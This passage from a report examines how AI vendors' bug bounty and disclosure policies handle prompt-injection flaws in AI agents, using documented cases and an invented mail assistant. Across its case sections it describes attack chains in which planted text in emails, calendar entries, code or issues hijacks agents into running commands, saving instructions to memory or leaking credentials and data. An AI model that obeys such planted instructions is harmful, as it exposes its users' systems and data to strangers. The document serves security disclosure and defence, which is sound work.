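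Better evidence can overcome some exclusions. Piao and colleagues identified nine vendors that actively encourage AI reports, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Five of the nine make exceptions to their exclusions for demonstrable harm, and four for reproducible findings or a strong PoC. One policy accepts a flaw only if the model's output serves to "change the state of a victim's account or data". On a plain reading, the invented assistant's memory is part of the victim's account, so the researcher could meet that condition without showing a leak.

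A vendor whose disclosure policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. The largest group in the study, 115 vendors, had not updated their policies for AI. One of them, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The study measured written policies, so it can't show how often vendors accept reports. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their report forms.

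### Rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub

Written policies have also changed quickly. In the study, OpenAI was among the vendors that sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. It had argued that model security problems were poorly suited to bounties because nobody could fix them directly. On 25 March 2026, seven months after the study's data ended, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some attacks on agents.

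The programme covers text from a third party that "reliably" hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. At that rate, a vendor's tester who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of seeing the attack work. An attack that works 8% of the time would fail all five attempts about two times in three. The threshold spares the vendor from repeating tests many times, but it excludes attacks that a criminal could profitably send to thousands of people.

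OpenAI does not define an attempt in its announcement, and for an attack through memory the definition could determine whether a report qualifies. At the rates assumed earlier, a single email followed by a single session leaks mail 8% of the time. If an attempt consists of five emails and three later sessions, the chance of at least one save to memory is 67% and the chance of a leak after that is 78%, so the attempt succeeds about 53% of the time if the results are independent. Sending five emails is still a realistic attack because a stranger can write more than once.

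Two other parts of the programme have no stated success rate. One covers potentially harmful agent actions not listed elsewhere, provided the report indicates "plausible and material harm". The other lets OpenAI consider unlisted flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. A report that a stranger's email can plant a lasting instruction might qualify under one of these, although OpenAI could reasonably reply that it is prompt injection and has to meet the 50% rule.

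Anthropic's HackerOne policy of 7 May 2026 requires researchers to validate every vulnerability and supply a working proof of concept. A report without enough detail to reproduce the issue earns no reward. Anthropic may close theoretical reports as "Not Applicable" if they come from automated scanners or if an AI wrote them. The policy doesn't set a success rate, so an attack that works one time in five could in principle pass.

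The bounty's scope is less clear. It covers flaws in infrastructure and code and excludes "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, but the policy does not name prompt injection. A hijacked agent involves both a model that responds badly and code that lets it act, so a researcher would do better to show which permission or check failed. Anthropic accepts model safety concerns at a separate email address, where it also asks for enough detail to replicate the issue.

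Some exclusions apply to particular agent features. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command. In May Anthropic was already working on a general fix for ways to bypass that prompt, and warned that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. Anthropic also holds users responsible if they let Claude Code edit files automatically, even if another program later runs one of those files. A researcher could spend weeks demonstrating either problem and receive no bounty.

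Reporting an unfinished finding through Anthropic's unpaid channel is not much easier. Under the company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, reporters should be ready to supply the steps to reproduce a flaw and supporting material such as scripts, screenshots or screen recordings. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. A recording of the assistant saving the instruction would be easier to produce than a script that works every time, but the researcher would still need to have seen the flaw occur.

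GitHub has the most explicit rule against reports that only infer harm. It asks for a working proof of concept that demonstrates "real exploitation and concrete security impact", and it treats a report as incomplete if the sender writes "this could lead to…" without showing that it does. GitHub tightened its rules after a sharp rise in reports that showed no real impact. Reports in categories it lists as ineligible can lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne.

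GitHub has a second rule that makes agent vulnerabilities harder to report. If a user chooses to give an AI tool content that contains a prompt injection, GitHub holds the user responsible for that choice. Its examples of attacker-controlled content include a "crafted issue", meaning a bug report written to carry out an attack. In the IBM penetration test described earlier, the code's owner tagged such a report for the assistant. Under GitHub's rule, that tag could count as a decision to trust the text.

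A good objection to applying the rule so broadly is that users cannot always review content before interacting with it, as GitHub expects. The IBM team's instructions were in a part of the bug report that the web page did not display, so the owner could not have reviewed them there. GitHub does want reports of attacks that bypass a real security control without requiring the user to actively trust malicious content. Unsolicited mail fits this exception better than a document the user opens, since the user of the invented assistant never chose to receive the planted email.

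| Programme | Proof | Position on attacks through planted text | Position on incomplete findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Reproducible at least 50% of the time | In scope if the agent does harm or leaks data | Case by case if there is a direct path to harm and a discrete fix |
| Anthropic bug bounty, May 2026 | Validated flaw with a working PoC | Not named; model responses are out of scope | No reward if Anthropic can't reproduce the issue |
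| Anthropic unpaid policy, February 2025 | Steps to reproduce, with scripts, screenshots or recordings | Not named; adversarial testing of models is out of scope | Anthropic may ask for more information |
| GitHub bug bounty | Working PoC with demonstrated impact | User's responsibility if the user chose the content | "Could lead to" makes a report incomplete |

Google and Microsoft have their own rules for grading AI flaws. According to the versions that Piao and colleagues had collected by August 2025, Google ran a separate programme for abuse risks and graded reports by impact and probability. Google rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That reason doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people.

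Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI and changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study. One of its categories, adversarial perturbation, covers inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". An attack that works half the time would not fit that description, though it might fit another category. Requiring deterministic output can exclude the unpredictable behaviour that makes agents hard to test.

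### Proof of impact and the limit on exploitation

Programmes that demand proof also limit how far a researcher may go to get it. Anthropic's policy requires a working PoC but forbids exploiting a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. Anthropic also tells researchers not to exfiltrate (copy out) any data they collect. CISA tells researchers to stop testing once they have established that a vulnerability exists. The model clauses in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* are stricter: reporters "MUST NOT exfiltrate any data under any circumstances".

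These limits protect other people's data and keep live services running, and they cause researchers little trouble with many ordinary flaws. A researcher who finds a way to run commands on a server can run a harmless one and stop, because people in the field understand what else an attacker could run. A harmless version of an attack on an agent is weaker evidence, and a researcher can fully prove a leak only by actually leaking data.

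In the invented example, the researcher would stop at different points under the two demands. The researcher proved that a flaw exists when the assistant saved the planted instruction. Under CISA's template, the researcher should stop then and send a report. Under a bounty with GitHub's standard, the same report would be incomplete because the leak is still only a possible result of the flaw. The researcher would have to run the later session and let the mail be sent.

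The usual solution is for researchers to attack only their own test accounts. Anthropic forbids attacks that compromise "any account that is not your own", which suggests that attacks on one's own account are acceptable. A researcher could put a random word in a test mailbox and see whether the assistant sends it to a second test account. If it does, the researcher has shown that data can leave the mailbox and has exposed nothing private.

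Even so, the test may violate the literal wording of some policies. CERT/CC's model clause makes no exception for invented data, even if it is only a random word. Anthropic's ban covers data the researcher collects, which could include the contents of a test mailbox. It would be strange for a vendor to punish a researcher for extracting their own fake data, but the researcher bears the risk that the vendor reads the rule literally. Anthropic invites questions about whether planned research fits its policy, and in the unpaid version it asks researchers to send them before they proceed.

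Repeated trials create a second conflict. One success is enough to confirm that a flaw exists, so on a strict reading every later trial goes beyond the minimum. CISA and its partners list "repeatedly accessing the system" among activities vendors may want to prohibit, though in the same guide they urge vendors to allow testing methods similar to those of real attackers. Anthropic forbids tools that generate substantial amounts of traffic. OpenAI's rule must permit some repetition, because a researcher can't show a 50% success rate without it, but OpenAI does not say how much in its announcement.

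Another difficulty is that an agent may connect to services its vendor doesn't control. OpenAI allows testing of risks from MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools, only if the researcher complies with any third party's terms. A vendor's promise not to sue over tests of its assistant doesn't bind other companies, such as one that runs a connected calendar. Under CISA's template, an agency promises only to make its authorisation known if a third party takes legal action against the researcher.

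The conflict is easier to manage if "minimum" means the least needed to prove the claim in the report. A saved instruction is enough to show that a stranger's email can write to memory. Showing that the email can cause a leak takes one leak of test data, and showing a success rate takes as many trials as are statistically necessary. This reading fits Anthropic's wording, since a researcher can't "reasonably prove" a leak by showing something else. Its weakness is that a researcher could justify almost any test by making a larger claim, although the bans on touching other people's accounts and disrupting the service would still apply.

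Researchers can't rely on that reading without the vendor's agreement. Anthropic's safe harbour depends on whether a researcher has acted in good faith, and the company keeps "final and sole discretion" over that judgment. Many other vendors offer no safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour terms in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that do not. Researchers working under policies that don't mention AI flaws therefore tend to have less protection as well as less guidance on what counts as proof.

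Vendors could remove much of this uncertainty by stating how many trials they permit and what kind of test data researchers may use. They could also accept a report that stops just before the harm and run the last step themselves, on a private copy of the system with no real users. The vendor would then bear some of the $6,000 cost instead of the researcher. Vendors that already receive too many weak reports would understandably hesitate to take on the extra work.

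### Payment for partial results

Most published rewards depend on a flaw's type and severity. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more for them than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for a conventional one. If a report doesn't prove the last step of an attack, the reward can be lower, because a vendor that has seen only a changed summary has little reason to grade the flaw as a data leak.

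Some programmes give small rewards for reports that don't show a serious vulnerability but lead to an improvement. GitHub sends branded merchandise for reports that show no significant security impact but lead it to change its code or documentation. It used to pay for these reports, but now wants to reserve the money for findings that affect security more. Anthropic may pay $100 if a report leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. At the $80 an hour assumed in the invented example, $100 covers 75 minutes of work.

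Both rewards depend on what the vendor changes after reading the report, which the researcher can't predict from the evidence alone, so neither is really a payment for a partial finding. A level 1 report could earn $100 from Anthropic if it prompts a new warning in the manual, while a level 2 report on the same product could earn nothing if Anthropic can't reproduce it. Still, the rewards show that a vendor may act on a report that doesn't qualify for a normal bounty.

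Other vendors can adjust the amount. Meta lists factors that reduce a payout, and the travel company Priceline reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way", according to Piao and colleagues. OpenAI's case-by-case category works similarly. This flexibility can help a researcher with an unusual finding, but it makes the reward hard to estimate before the researcher spends money on a demonstration.

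The rules on duplicates affect when to send a report. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic rewards the first report it received, provided it can fully reproduce the flaw from that report. A researcher who sends an incomplete report early could therefore lose the reward to someone who sends a complete one later. Waiting is also risky, because another researcher may report the flaw first. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty, so reporting the memory write now and the leak next month would probably not earn two.

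The researcher in the example may be able to avoid this by reporting only the memory write. They can already give Anthropic, or a vendor with the same rules, everything needed to reproduce the write, including a warning that it may take 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The report is complete and keeps its place in the queue if the vendor accepts the write as a flaw in its own right, but the early submission date doesn't count if the vendor insists on seeing a leak.

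Researchers who wait also risk a change in the rules. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to AI-related terms at 46 vendors by August 2025, and 36 of them concerned rewards. Anthropic judges a flaw by the policy in force when the researcher discloses it, so a demonstration that takes two months to build may have to meet a standard that did not exist when the work began.

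## How vendors have answered reports about AI agents

Researchers published many of their exchanges with vendors in 2025 and 2026, and vendors did not always respond better to stronger evidence. Microsoft and Anthropic each rejected a report that demonstrated a complete attack on one of their products, while the train operator Eurostar fixed flaws even though the testers had only inferred the worst consequence.

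A vendor may refuse a report because it doubts that the attack works or does the harm described. A further demonstration can remove that doubt. A vendor may also accept that the agent did what the researcher says but refuse the report because it denies that this crossed a security boundary it had promised to maintain. More successful trials won't change that answer. In the hypothetical mail assistant example, the $6,000 demonstration would protect the researcher only against the first kind of refusal.

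### Complete attacks and the user's consent

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack it calls Friendly Fire. Its *Exploit Brief* describes how Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to check someone else's code for security problems. Text in the code's documentation led the agents to run a stranger's program on the reviewer's computer without asking first. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for one Anthropic model, and it worked unchanged on two newer ones and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs the newer Anthropic models detected something odd about the program but still ran it.

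The researchers stopped once the program had run, so they demonstrated control of the computer but not theft. They repeated the attack "numerous times" without publishing a success rate. The finding fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. AI Now told the companies anyway and offered to help reproduce it, but reports no answer from either. According to The Hacker News (2026), users have no patch to wait for. AI Now thinks nobody can fix the weakness in the model itself, and advises people not to give untrusted code to an agent that can run commands.

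A vendor could fairly reply that the user turned on a mode in which the agent approves most of its own commands, and that both products offer stricter modes. But Anthropic and OpenAI advertise these self-approving modes as safer alternatives to full autonomy. It is also hard to argue that users who asked for a security review of the code had chosen to trust it.

The developers of one agent that IBM tested in 2025, a GitHub assistant, relied heavily on the user's consent. When Eykholt and colleagues asked what protections the assistant had before the test, the developers answered that a user who tags an issue for the agent consents to "any and all actions" it performs. But the IBM team reached internal storage that also held copies of other repositories registered with the service, and the owner of one repository can't consent on behalf of the other owners.

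IBM's second target was a platform on which customers build their own agents. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The platform was meant to let customers run code, but a flaw let that code reach security certificates, the addresses of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions. Eykholt and colleagues likewise treated a customer who deliberately builds a malicious agent as out of scope, and looked for ways to harm the platform. They gave the people responsible the technical details needed for a fix.

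### Refusals that more proof would not have changed

The vendor asked Tenable, a security company, for proof, then rejected its report over whether the attack crossed a security boundary. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack on an assistant in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. Text planted in a project could make the assistant run a program that sent a file from the user's computer to an outside server. The attack did not work on every attempt, and some actions needed the user's approval.

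Tenable first asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025, but GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August Tenable sent the finding to Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video, but Tenable didn't see the request until September and sent a video on the 10th. On 3 October Microsoft replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, a feature that lets users tell the editor whether they trust a folder.

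Microsoft does not dispute that the attack works, according to Tenable's summary of its answer. The answer is defensible, because a programming tool has to run a project's code at some point, and a user who marks a folder as trusted accepts some of that risk. But people trust a folder to work on its code, and may not expect the assistant to follow instructions in it. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October. Two days later Microsoft said it was passing the information to its engineers, but Tenable's advisory says users should not expect a fix.

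Anthropic gave a similar answer about Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Claude to other programs on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a complete attack that started with a calendar entry. When the user asked Claude to check recent events and take care of them, Claude passed instructions from the calendar to an extension that could run commands with the user's full privileges. LayerX, which sells browser security, gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.

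Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions because it "falls outside our current threat model", Infosecurity Magazine reported in February 2026 in *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A threat model is the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. An Anthropic spokesperson said the victim would need to have installed the tools intentionally and allowed them to run without prompts. The company recommends the same caution with these tools as with any third-party software.

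Anthropic has a good case that someone who turns off the prompts removes the check most likely to stop the attack. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs commands without the user's explicit consent. A user who installs both tools hasn't clearly given that consent, because they may not have considered how Claude could combine them. LayerX could have weakened Anthropic's argument by making the attack work with the prompts on, but not by repeating the original attack.

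The lack of a self-contained fix probably mattered too. LayerX acknowledges that a remedy may require Anthropic to restrict the model's autonomy or redesign how the extensions trust one another. Anthropic did patch a different set of flaws, described by BeyondMachines, in its own desktop extensions. Those flaws could also let a malicious web page trigger commands on the user's computer, but developers could fix them by properly escaping text (marking it as plain data) before it reached a command.

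### Attacks on a protection the vendor had built

Vendors have a harder time calling an attack intended behaviour if it defeats one of their own protections. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes three popular agents that run some commands automatically and ask a person to approve others. The security firm found ways to misuse the automatically approved commands to run anything it chose, and required each attack to work from a single prompt.

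Trail of Bits published its findings in October 2025 without naming the products because disclosure was still under way, so the post doesn't include how the vendors answered or how quickly they fixed the flaws. Its examples also start with a prompt typed directly into the agent. Trail of Bits says the same prompts work when an attacker plants them in code comments or logs, but doesn't show this in the post. Researchers had already found comparable flaws in Claude Code and Cursor. The Claude Code flaw received a CVE ID, and the Cursor flaw was the subject of a security advisory.

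Google has responded differently to two reports of attacks on Antigravity, its coding tool. In November, Willison (2025) quoted a researcher who had reported that an attacker could use planted text to obtain a user's information, and who said Google had flagged the report as intended behaviour. On 6 January 2026, the firm Pillar Security reported an attack that could run commands even in Secure Mode, a setting for extra protection. According to CyberScoop, Google patched it on 28 February, 53 days later, and paid a bounty.

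Running commands is more serious than leaking some information, so Secure Mode may not explain the whole difference. Still, the attack got past a setting meant to stop it, so Google could hardly call it intended behaviour.

Antigravity also shows the limits of treating trust as the user's choice. Within 24 hours of Antigravity's launch, the security company Mindgard found that a malicious project could install code that ran every time the program started, even after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled the program. The victim first had to mark the project as trusted, but users could not use the product without doing so.

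### Answers that changed with the evidence

Microsoft (2025) describes indirect prompt injection as a technique that can lead to several kinds of security impact, so a report to the company may need to show which of them the injection causes.

An older case shows how much an end-to-end demonstration can help. Security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* that on 17 January 2024 he reported one component of an attack to Microsoft, which closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the component would be more serious as part of a chain, but got no response. On 10 February he submitted a complete attack that extracted sales data, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later.

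Microsoft also accepted a report from the security company Aim on EchoLeak, a complete attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The outcome was the kind the researcher suspects in the invented mail assistant. In Aim's account in Fortune (2025), an outsider sent an innocent-looking email, which Copilot read in the background. Copilot then collected sensitive data from internal files and hid where its instructions had come from. The victim did not have to click on anything.

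Aim reported a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Another Copilot flaw took longer to fix. Researchers at the security company Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

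Microsoft rejected four Copilot reports by the engineer John Russell because they did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities, according to TecnetOne. One report described injected text that exposed the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model. Exposing those instructions may help an attacker but does not by itself give anyone access to a customer's data.

ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces an account by the researcher Aonan Guan, who attacked three agents that work on code stored at GitHub. In each case, text from an outsider led the agent to reveal secret keys belonging to the project. GitHub closed the report on its Copilot agent, saying that it had been unable to reproduce the attack and that the issue was known and posed no significant risk. It later changed its answer because of evidence about the product's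 design.

Guan replied with parts of the agent's code, recovered from the published program, including a filter meant to keep those keys away from commands the agent ran. This was evidence that GitHub itself had intended to keep the two separate and that the attack broke that separation. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but still described the problem as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict.

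The other two vendors, Google and Anthropic, accepted Guan's reports. Google paid $1,337. Anthropic rated the flaw in its code-review tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity but paid $100, the amount its May 2026 policy offers for reports that improve its documentation. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added a warning to the documentation and blocked the command Guan had used. Guan says another command achieves the same result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the companies publicised the flaws after paying.

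By August 2026, Anthropic had handled a related attack differently, issuing several patches and assigning CVE-2026-54316. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers used a GitHub issue to run commands through Claude Code in Anthropic's own repository and steal credentials. Anthropic could not easily have blamed a customer's configuration, because it was running the agent itself.

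### Similar flaws at five vendors

Researchers at the security company Cymulate reported related flaws to five vendors in early 2026, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes the attacks, all of which used the contents of a project folder to run commands on the user's computer. Four of the tools could run a stranger's program from the folder in place of a trusted program with the same name. In the fifth, Amazon's coding tool Kiro, planted text could make the agent change settings so that a command ran the next time the user opened the project.

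OpenAI closed the report on its Codex desktop app as "Not Applicable" after eight days, reasoning that an attacker who can replace a program on someone's computer already has access to the system. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that the hostile program only had to be in a project the user downloaded, and that the app ran it when the user opened the project's folder. OpenAI reviewed the reply and kept its decision.

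Cursor also took eight days, and closed the report because findings that need a malicious program "lack an attack vector". Kalendarov and colleagues had already shown that planted text could make Cursor's agent create the program itself. They sent a rebuttal and heard nothing more. Cursor's response reads like a refusal for lack of proof, since it claims the attack has no first step, but a further trial would have repeated evidence that Cursor already had.

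GitHub accepted a report of a flaw in its Copilot command-line tool and paid a bounty, but lowered its severity rating and did not commit to a fix. The hostile program ran before the tool asked whether the user trusted the folder, so GitHub could not rely on the user's decision, as Microsoft had in the Tenable case. Google eventually recognised the flaw in its Gemini tool as valid, but had not released a patch when Cymulate published.

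Amazon fixed Kiro by requiring the user's approval before the agent changes sensitive settings. It assigned CVE-2026-10591, with a severity of 8.8, about four months after the report, when Cymulate had already disclosed the flaw publicly. Kalendarov and colleagues had pointed out that other coding tools, including Visual Studio Code, already restricted such changes, which gave Amazon an established boundary and an obvious fix.

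Of the five attacks, only those on Cursor and Kiro used planted text to make the agent create the hostile file or setting. But Cymulate showed code running on the user's computer in all five cases, and only Amazon's users had a confirmed fix by early June.

### A partial finding that Eurostar fixed

Eurostar's customer-service assistant answered general questions and had no tools for changing bookings, so it was closer to a chatbot than an agent. The case is still useful because Eurostar fixed the flaws without seeing the most serious attack. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes how Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners tested the chatbot under Eurostar's disclosure programme.

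Donald got past the chatbot's content checks, made it reveal its instructions and made it display formatted web content in his own chat window. He also found that the server accepted made-up conversation and message identifiers. From this he inferred that an attacker might be able to put a malicious script into another customer's chat, but he did not run that attack. His findings are level 2 evidence for the claim about other customers, and they leave a clear gap because nobody had seen the server store the script and replay it to someone else.

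mldangelo, a developer of the AI testing tool Promptfoo, argues that most of the report did not describe vulnerabilities. Donald had shown neither access to another person's data nor an unauthorised action, and the web content appeared only in his own browser. A working attack on a second customer would have changed that assessment, but mldangelo notes that testing for one would have been out of scope. Eurostar told City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* that the chatbot had no connection to customer accounts and that no data had been at risk.

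mldangelo is right about what the evidence proved, but the absence of proven harm did not prevent a repair. The developers could check identifiers and clean up the chatbot's output without first settling whether an attacker could reach another customer. Eurostar's fixes do not establish that it accepted Donald's view of the danger.

Most of the known delay at Eurostar came from losing track of the report, not from questions about proof. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, Pen Test Partners wrote to Eurostar on 11 June 2025, got no reply and reached its head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. Eurostar had outsourced its disclosure programme in the meantime and had no record of the report. At one point it suggested that the testers were attempting blackmail. Before publishing on 22 December, Pen Test Partners confirmed that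 Eurostar had fixed the flaws, though Donald said he still did not know whether every fix was complete.

### Which cases become public

Published cases over-represent finished exploits. A complete takeover makes a better article or conference talk than one suspicious response, and several of these researchers work for companies that sell security products. Rehberger prepared new working attacks and videos for all five flaws described in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. A partial report may never become public if the vendor quietly closes it or uses it to make a repair. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, GitHub does not disclose reports it rates as low severity.

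Disputes may also be over-represented, because a refusal gives the researcher a reason to publish and less reason to wait. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed the flaws Rehberger disclosed in August 2025 and found that vendors had fixed some but left an alarming number open. Researchers also wrote most of the accounts, which often reduce the vendor's reasoning to a sentence or two. The cases can show why vendors refuse reports, but not how often they accept partial findings.

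In the table, a complete attack on the real product counts as level 3 even if the researchers did not publish a success rate.

| Report | Level | Boundary crossed | Vendor's answer | Time to fix | Payment and CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen Test Partners, Eurostar chatbot | 2 for harm to other customers | None shown between customers | Fixed, with no data at risk according to Eurostar | Just over six months at most | None known |
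| Aim, EchoLeak | 3 | Outsider's email to internal files | Accepted | About four months | No payment known; CVE-2025-32711 |
| Guan, GitHub Copilot agent | 3 | Outsider's text to a project's secret keys | Closed, then reopened as an architectural limitation | No full fix announced | $500; no CVE known |
| Kalendarov and colleagues, Amazon Kiro | 3 | Planted text to commands on the user's computer | Accepted | Within about four months | No payment known; CVE-2026-10591 |
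| Tenable, GitHub Copilot Chat | 3 | Project files to commands on the user's computer | Refused as intended design | No fix planned | No payment or CVE known; Tenable's own advisory |
| LayerX, Claude Desktop Extensions | 3 | Calendar entry to commands on the user's computer | Refused as outside the threat model | Fix declined | None known |
| AI Now Institute, Claude Code and Codex | 3 | Code under review to commands on the reviewer's computer | No answer reported; outside both policies | No patch | None known |
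| Trail of Bits, three unnamed agents | 3 for prompts typed directly | Past the user's approval to commands on the computer | Not public in October 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Eykholt and colleagues, GitHub assistant | 3 | Outsider's bug report to the assistant's servers | Developers had treated tagging as consent | None known | None known |

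## Deciding whether to report a flaw that has not been fully demonstrated

The researcher in the invented example has seen a stranger's email plant an instruction in the assistant's memory, but has not seen any mail leak. They can finish the demonstration, report the partial finding, pass it to someone better equipped, publish the general weakness, or say nothing. Saying nothing takes no effort, but it leaves the assistant's users exposed if mail can leak.

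### Alternatives to a full demonstration

A researcher can send a description first and demonstrate the attack only if the vendor asks. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a team that did this with a side-channel attack, which uses information that a system gives away indirectly. In June 2025 the team sent 28 AI providers a technical description and gave a proof of concept to those that asked for one. By November OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes, other providers had declined to, and several had never replied. The team already had a working attack, so the case doesn't show how those companies would have treated a flaw that had not been fully demonstrated.

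When the official channel fails, contacting individual researchers at the company can help. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two reports to Anthropic's user-safety address, in April and May 2026, that received no meaningful feedback. The team then wrote to individual safety researchers at Anthropic, using the addresses listed in those researchers' published papers. One replied and promised to circulate the details.

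Someone with more time or equipment may also be able to show harm that the first researcher could only suspect. In May 2026 a researcher named Green told model providers about a flaw in how they handled reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. According to Green, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes how a second team extended the attack and recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information from public datasets. All the providers acknowledged receiving the second report, and the attack then stopped working. The stronger evidence may have prompted the providers to act, though they could also have been working on a fix since May.

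A researcher who hands a finding to someone else can still get credit for it. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, all collaborators on an accepted report receive the full reputation points and split the bounty.

Publishing the general weakness makes sense when the problem is already widely known. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, withheld its exact prompts but notified no vendor, because other researchers had already described the techniques. But few people know that the invented assistant saves instructions from incoming mail, so even a vague article could show attackers where to look before the vendor can respond.

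### The invented example in money

The figures in this calculation are assumptions. A full demonstration costs the $6,000 estimated earlier and has a 40% chance of earning a $5,000 award. A partial report takes three hours at $80 an hour and has a 10% chance of earning $1,000.

| Choice | Cost to the researcher | Expected award | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | $6,000 | $2,000 | –$4,000 |
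| Partial report | $240 | $100 | –$140 |
| Silence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A researcher who cares only about money should not report the flaw. Even a guaranteed award of $5,000 would not cover the cost of the demonstration. With a 40% chance of an award, the demonstration would break even only if the award rose to $15,000 or the cost fell to $2,000. The partial report would break even if the chance of an award rose to 24%, or if the researcher could write it in 75 minutes.

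Published awards suggest that $5,000 is a reasonable figure for a serious flaw. GitHub's *Next chapter* lists awards of $250, $2,000, $5,000 or $10,000, depending on severity, for reports sent to its public programme since 27 July 2026. The demonstration would need a 60% chance of earning the top award to break even. GitHub's invitation-only programme pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw, which would lower the required chance to 30%, but researchers must first qualify, for example with two high-severity findings.

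OpenAI's safety bounty has paid much less. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported six rewarded vulnerabilities and an average payment of $250 over the latest three months. At that average, a partial report certain to earn an award would net the researcher $10.

The result is very different if the calculation includes the vendor and the users. Suppose the leak has a 30% chance of being real and would cause $100,000 of harm, all of which a report would prevent. The vendor can test the claim for $600 because it can inspect the assistant's memory and run the later session on a private copy. The report's expected benefit is $30,000, which leaves $29,160 for everyone combined after subtracting the vendor's $600 and the researcher's $240. An award doesn't change this total because it moves money from the vendor to the researcher.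 The calculation leaves out the cost of a fix.

If the award requires a leak, the 30% figure also means that the researcher's chance of winning it is at most 30%, not the 40% assumed earlier. Building the demonstration then loses at least $4,500 on average.

Stopping at the first leak would reduce the loss. Set-up, one month of accounts, 20 six-minute sessions and a three-hour report would cost about $1,960. At the success rates assumed earlier, those sessions would reveal a real leak about nine times in ten. The researcher would have about a 27% chance of the $5,000 award and an expected loss of about $600. This works only if the programme will pay for one leak without a measured success rate.

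The value of a partial report to everyone is the chance that the flaw is real, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm the report prevents, minus the costs of writing and testing the report. The table keeps the writing cost at $240 and varies the other terms.

| Case | Chance the flaw is real | Share of harm prevented | Harm | Vendor's test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
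| Starting assumptions | 30% | 100% | $100,000 | $600 | $29,160 |
| Vendor rarely acts | 30% | 10% | $100,000 | $600 | $2,160 |
| Flaw is very unlikely | 1% | 100% | $100,000 | $600 | $160 |
| Vendor rarely acts and testing is expensive | 30% | 10% | $100,000 | $6,000 | –$3,240 |
| Doubtful flaw with limited harm | 5% | 50% | $10,000 | $600 | –$590 |

With the other starting assumptions unchanged, the report is worth sending if the flaw has more than a 0.84% chance of being real, or if the harm exceeds $2,800. The hardest input to estimate is the share of the harm that the report would prevent. This share is low if the vendor is likely to refuse the report, or if somebody else would soon report the same flaw.

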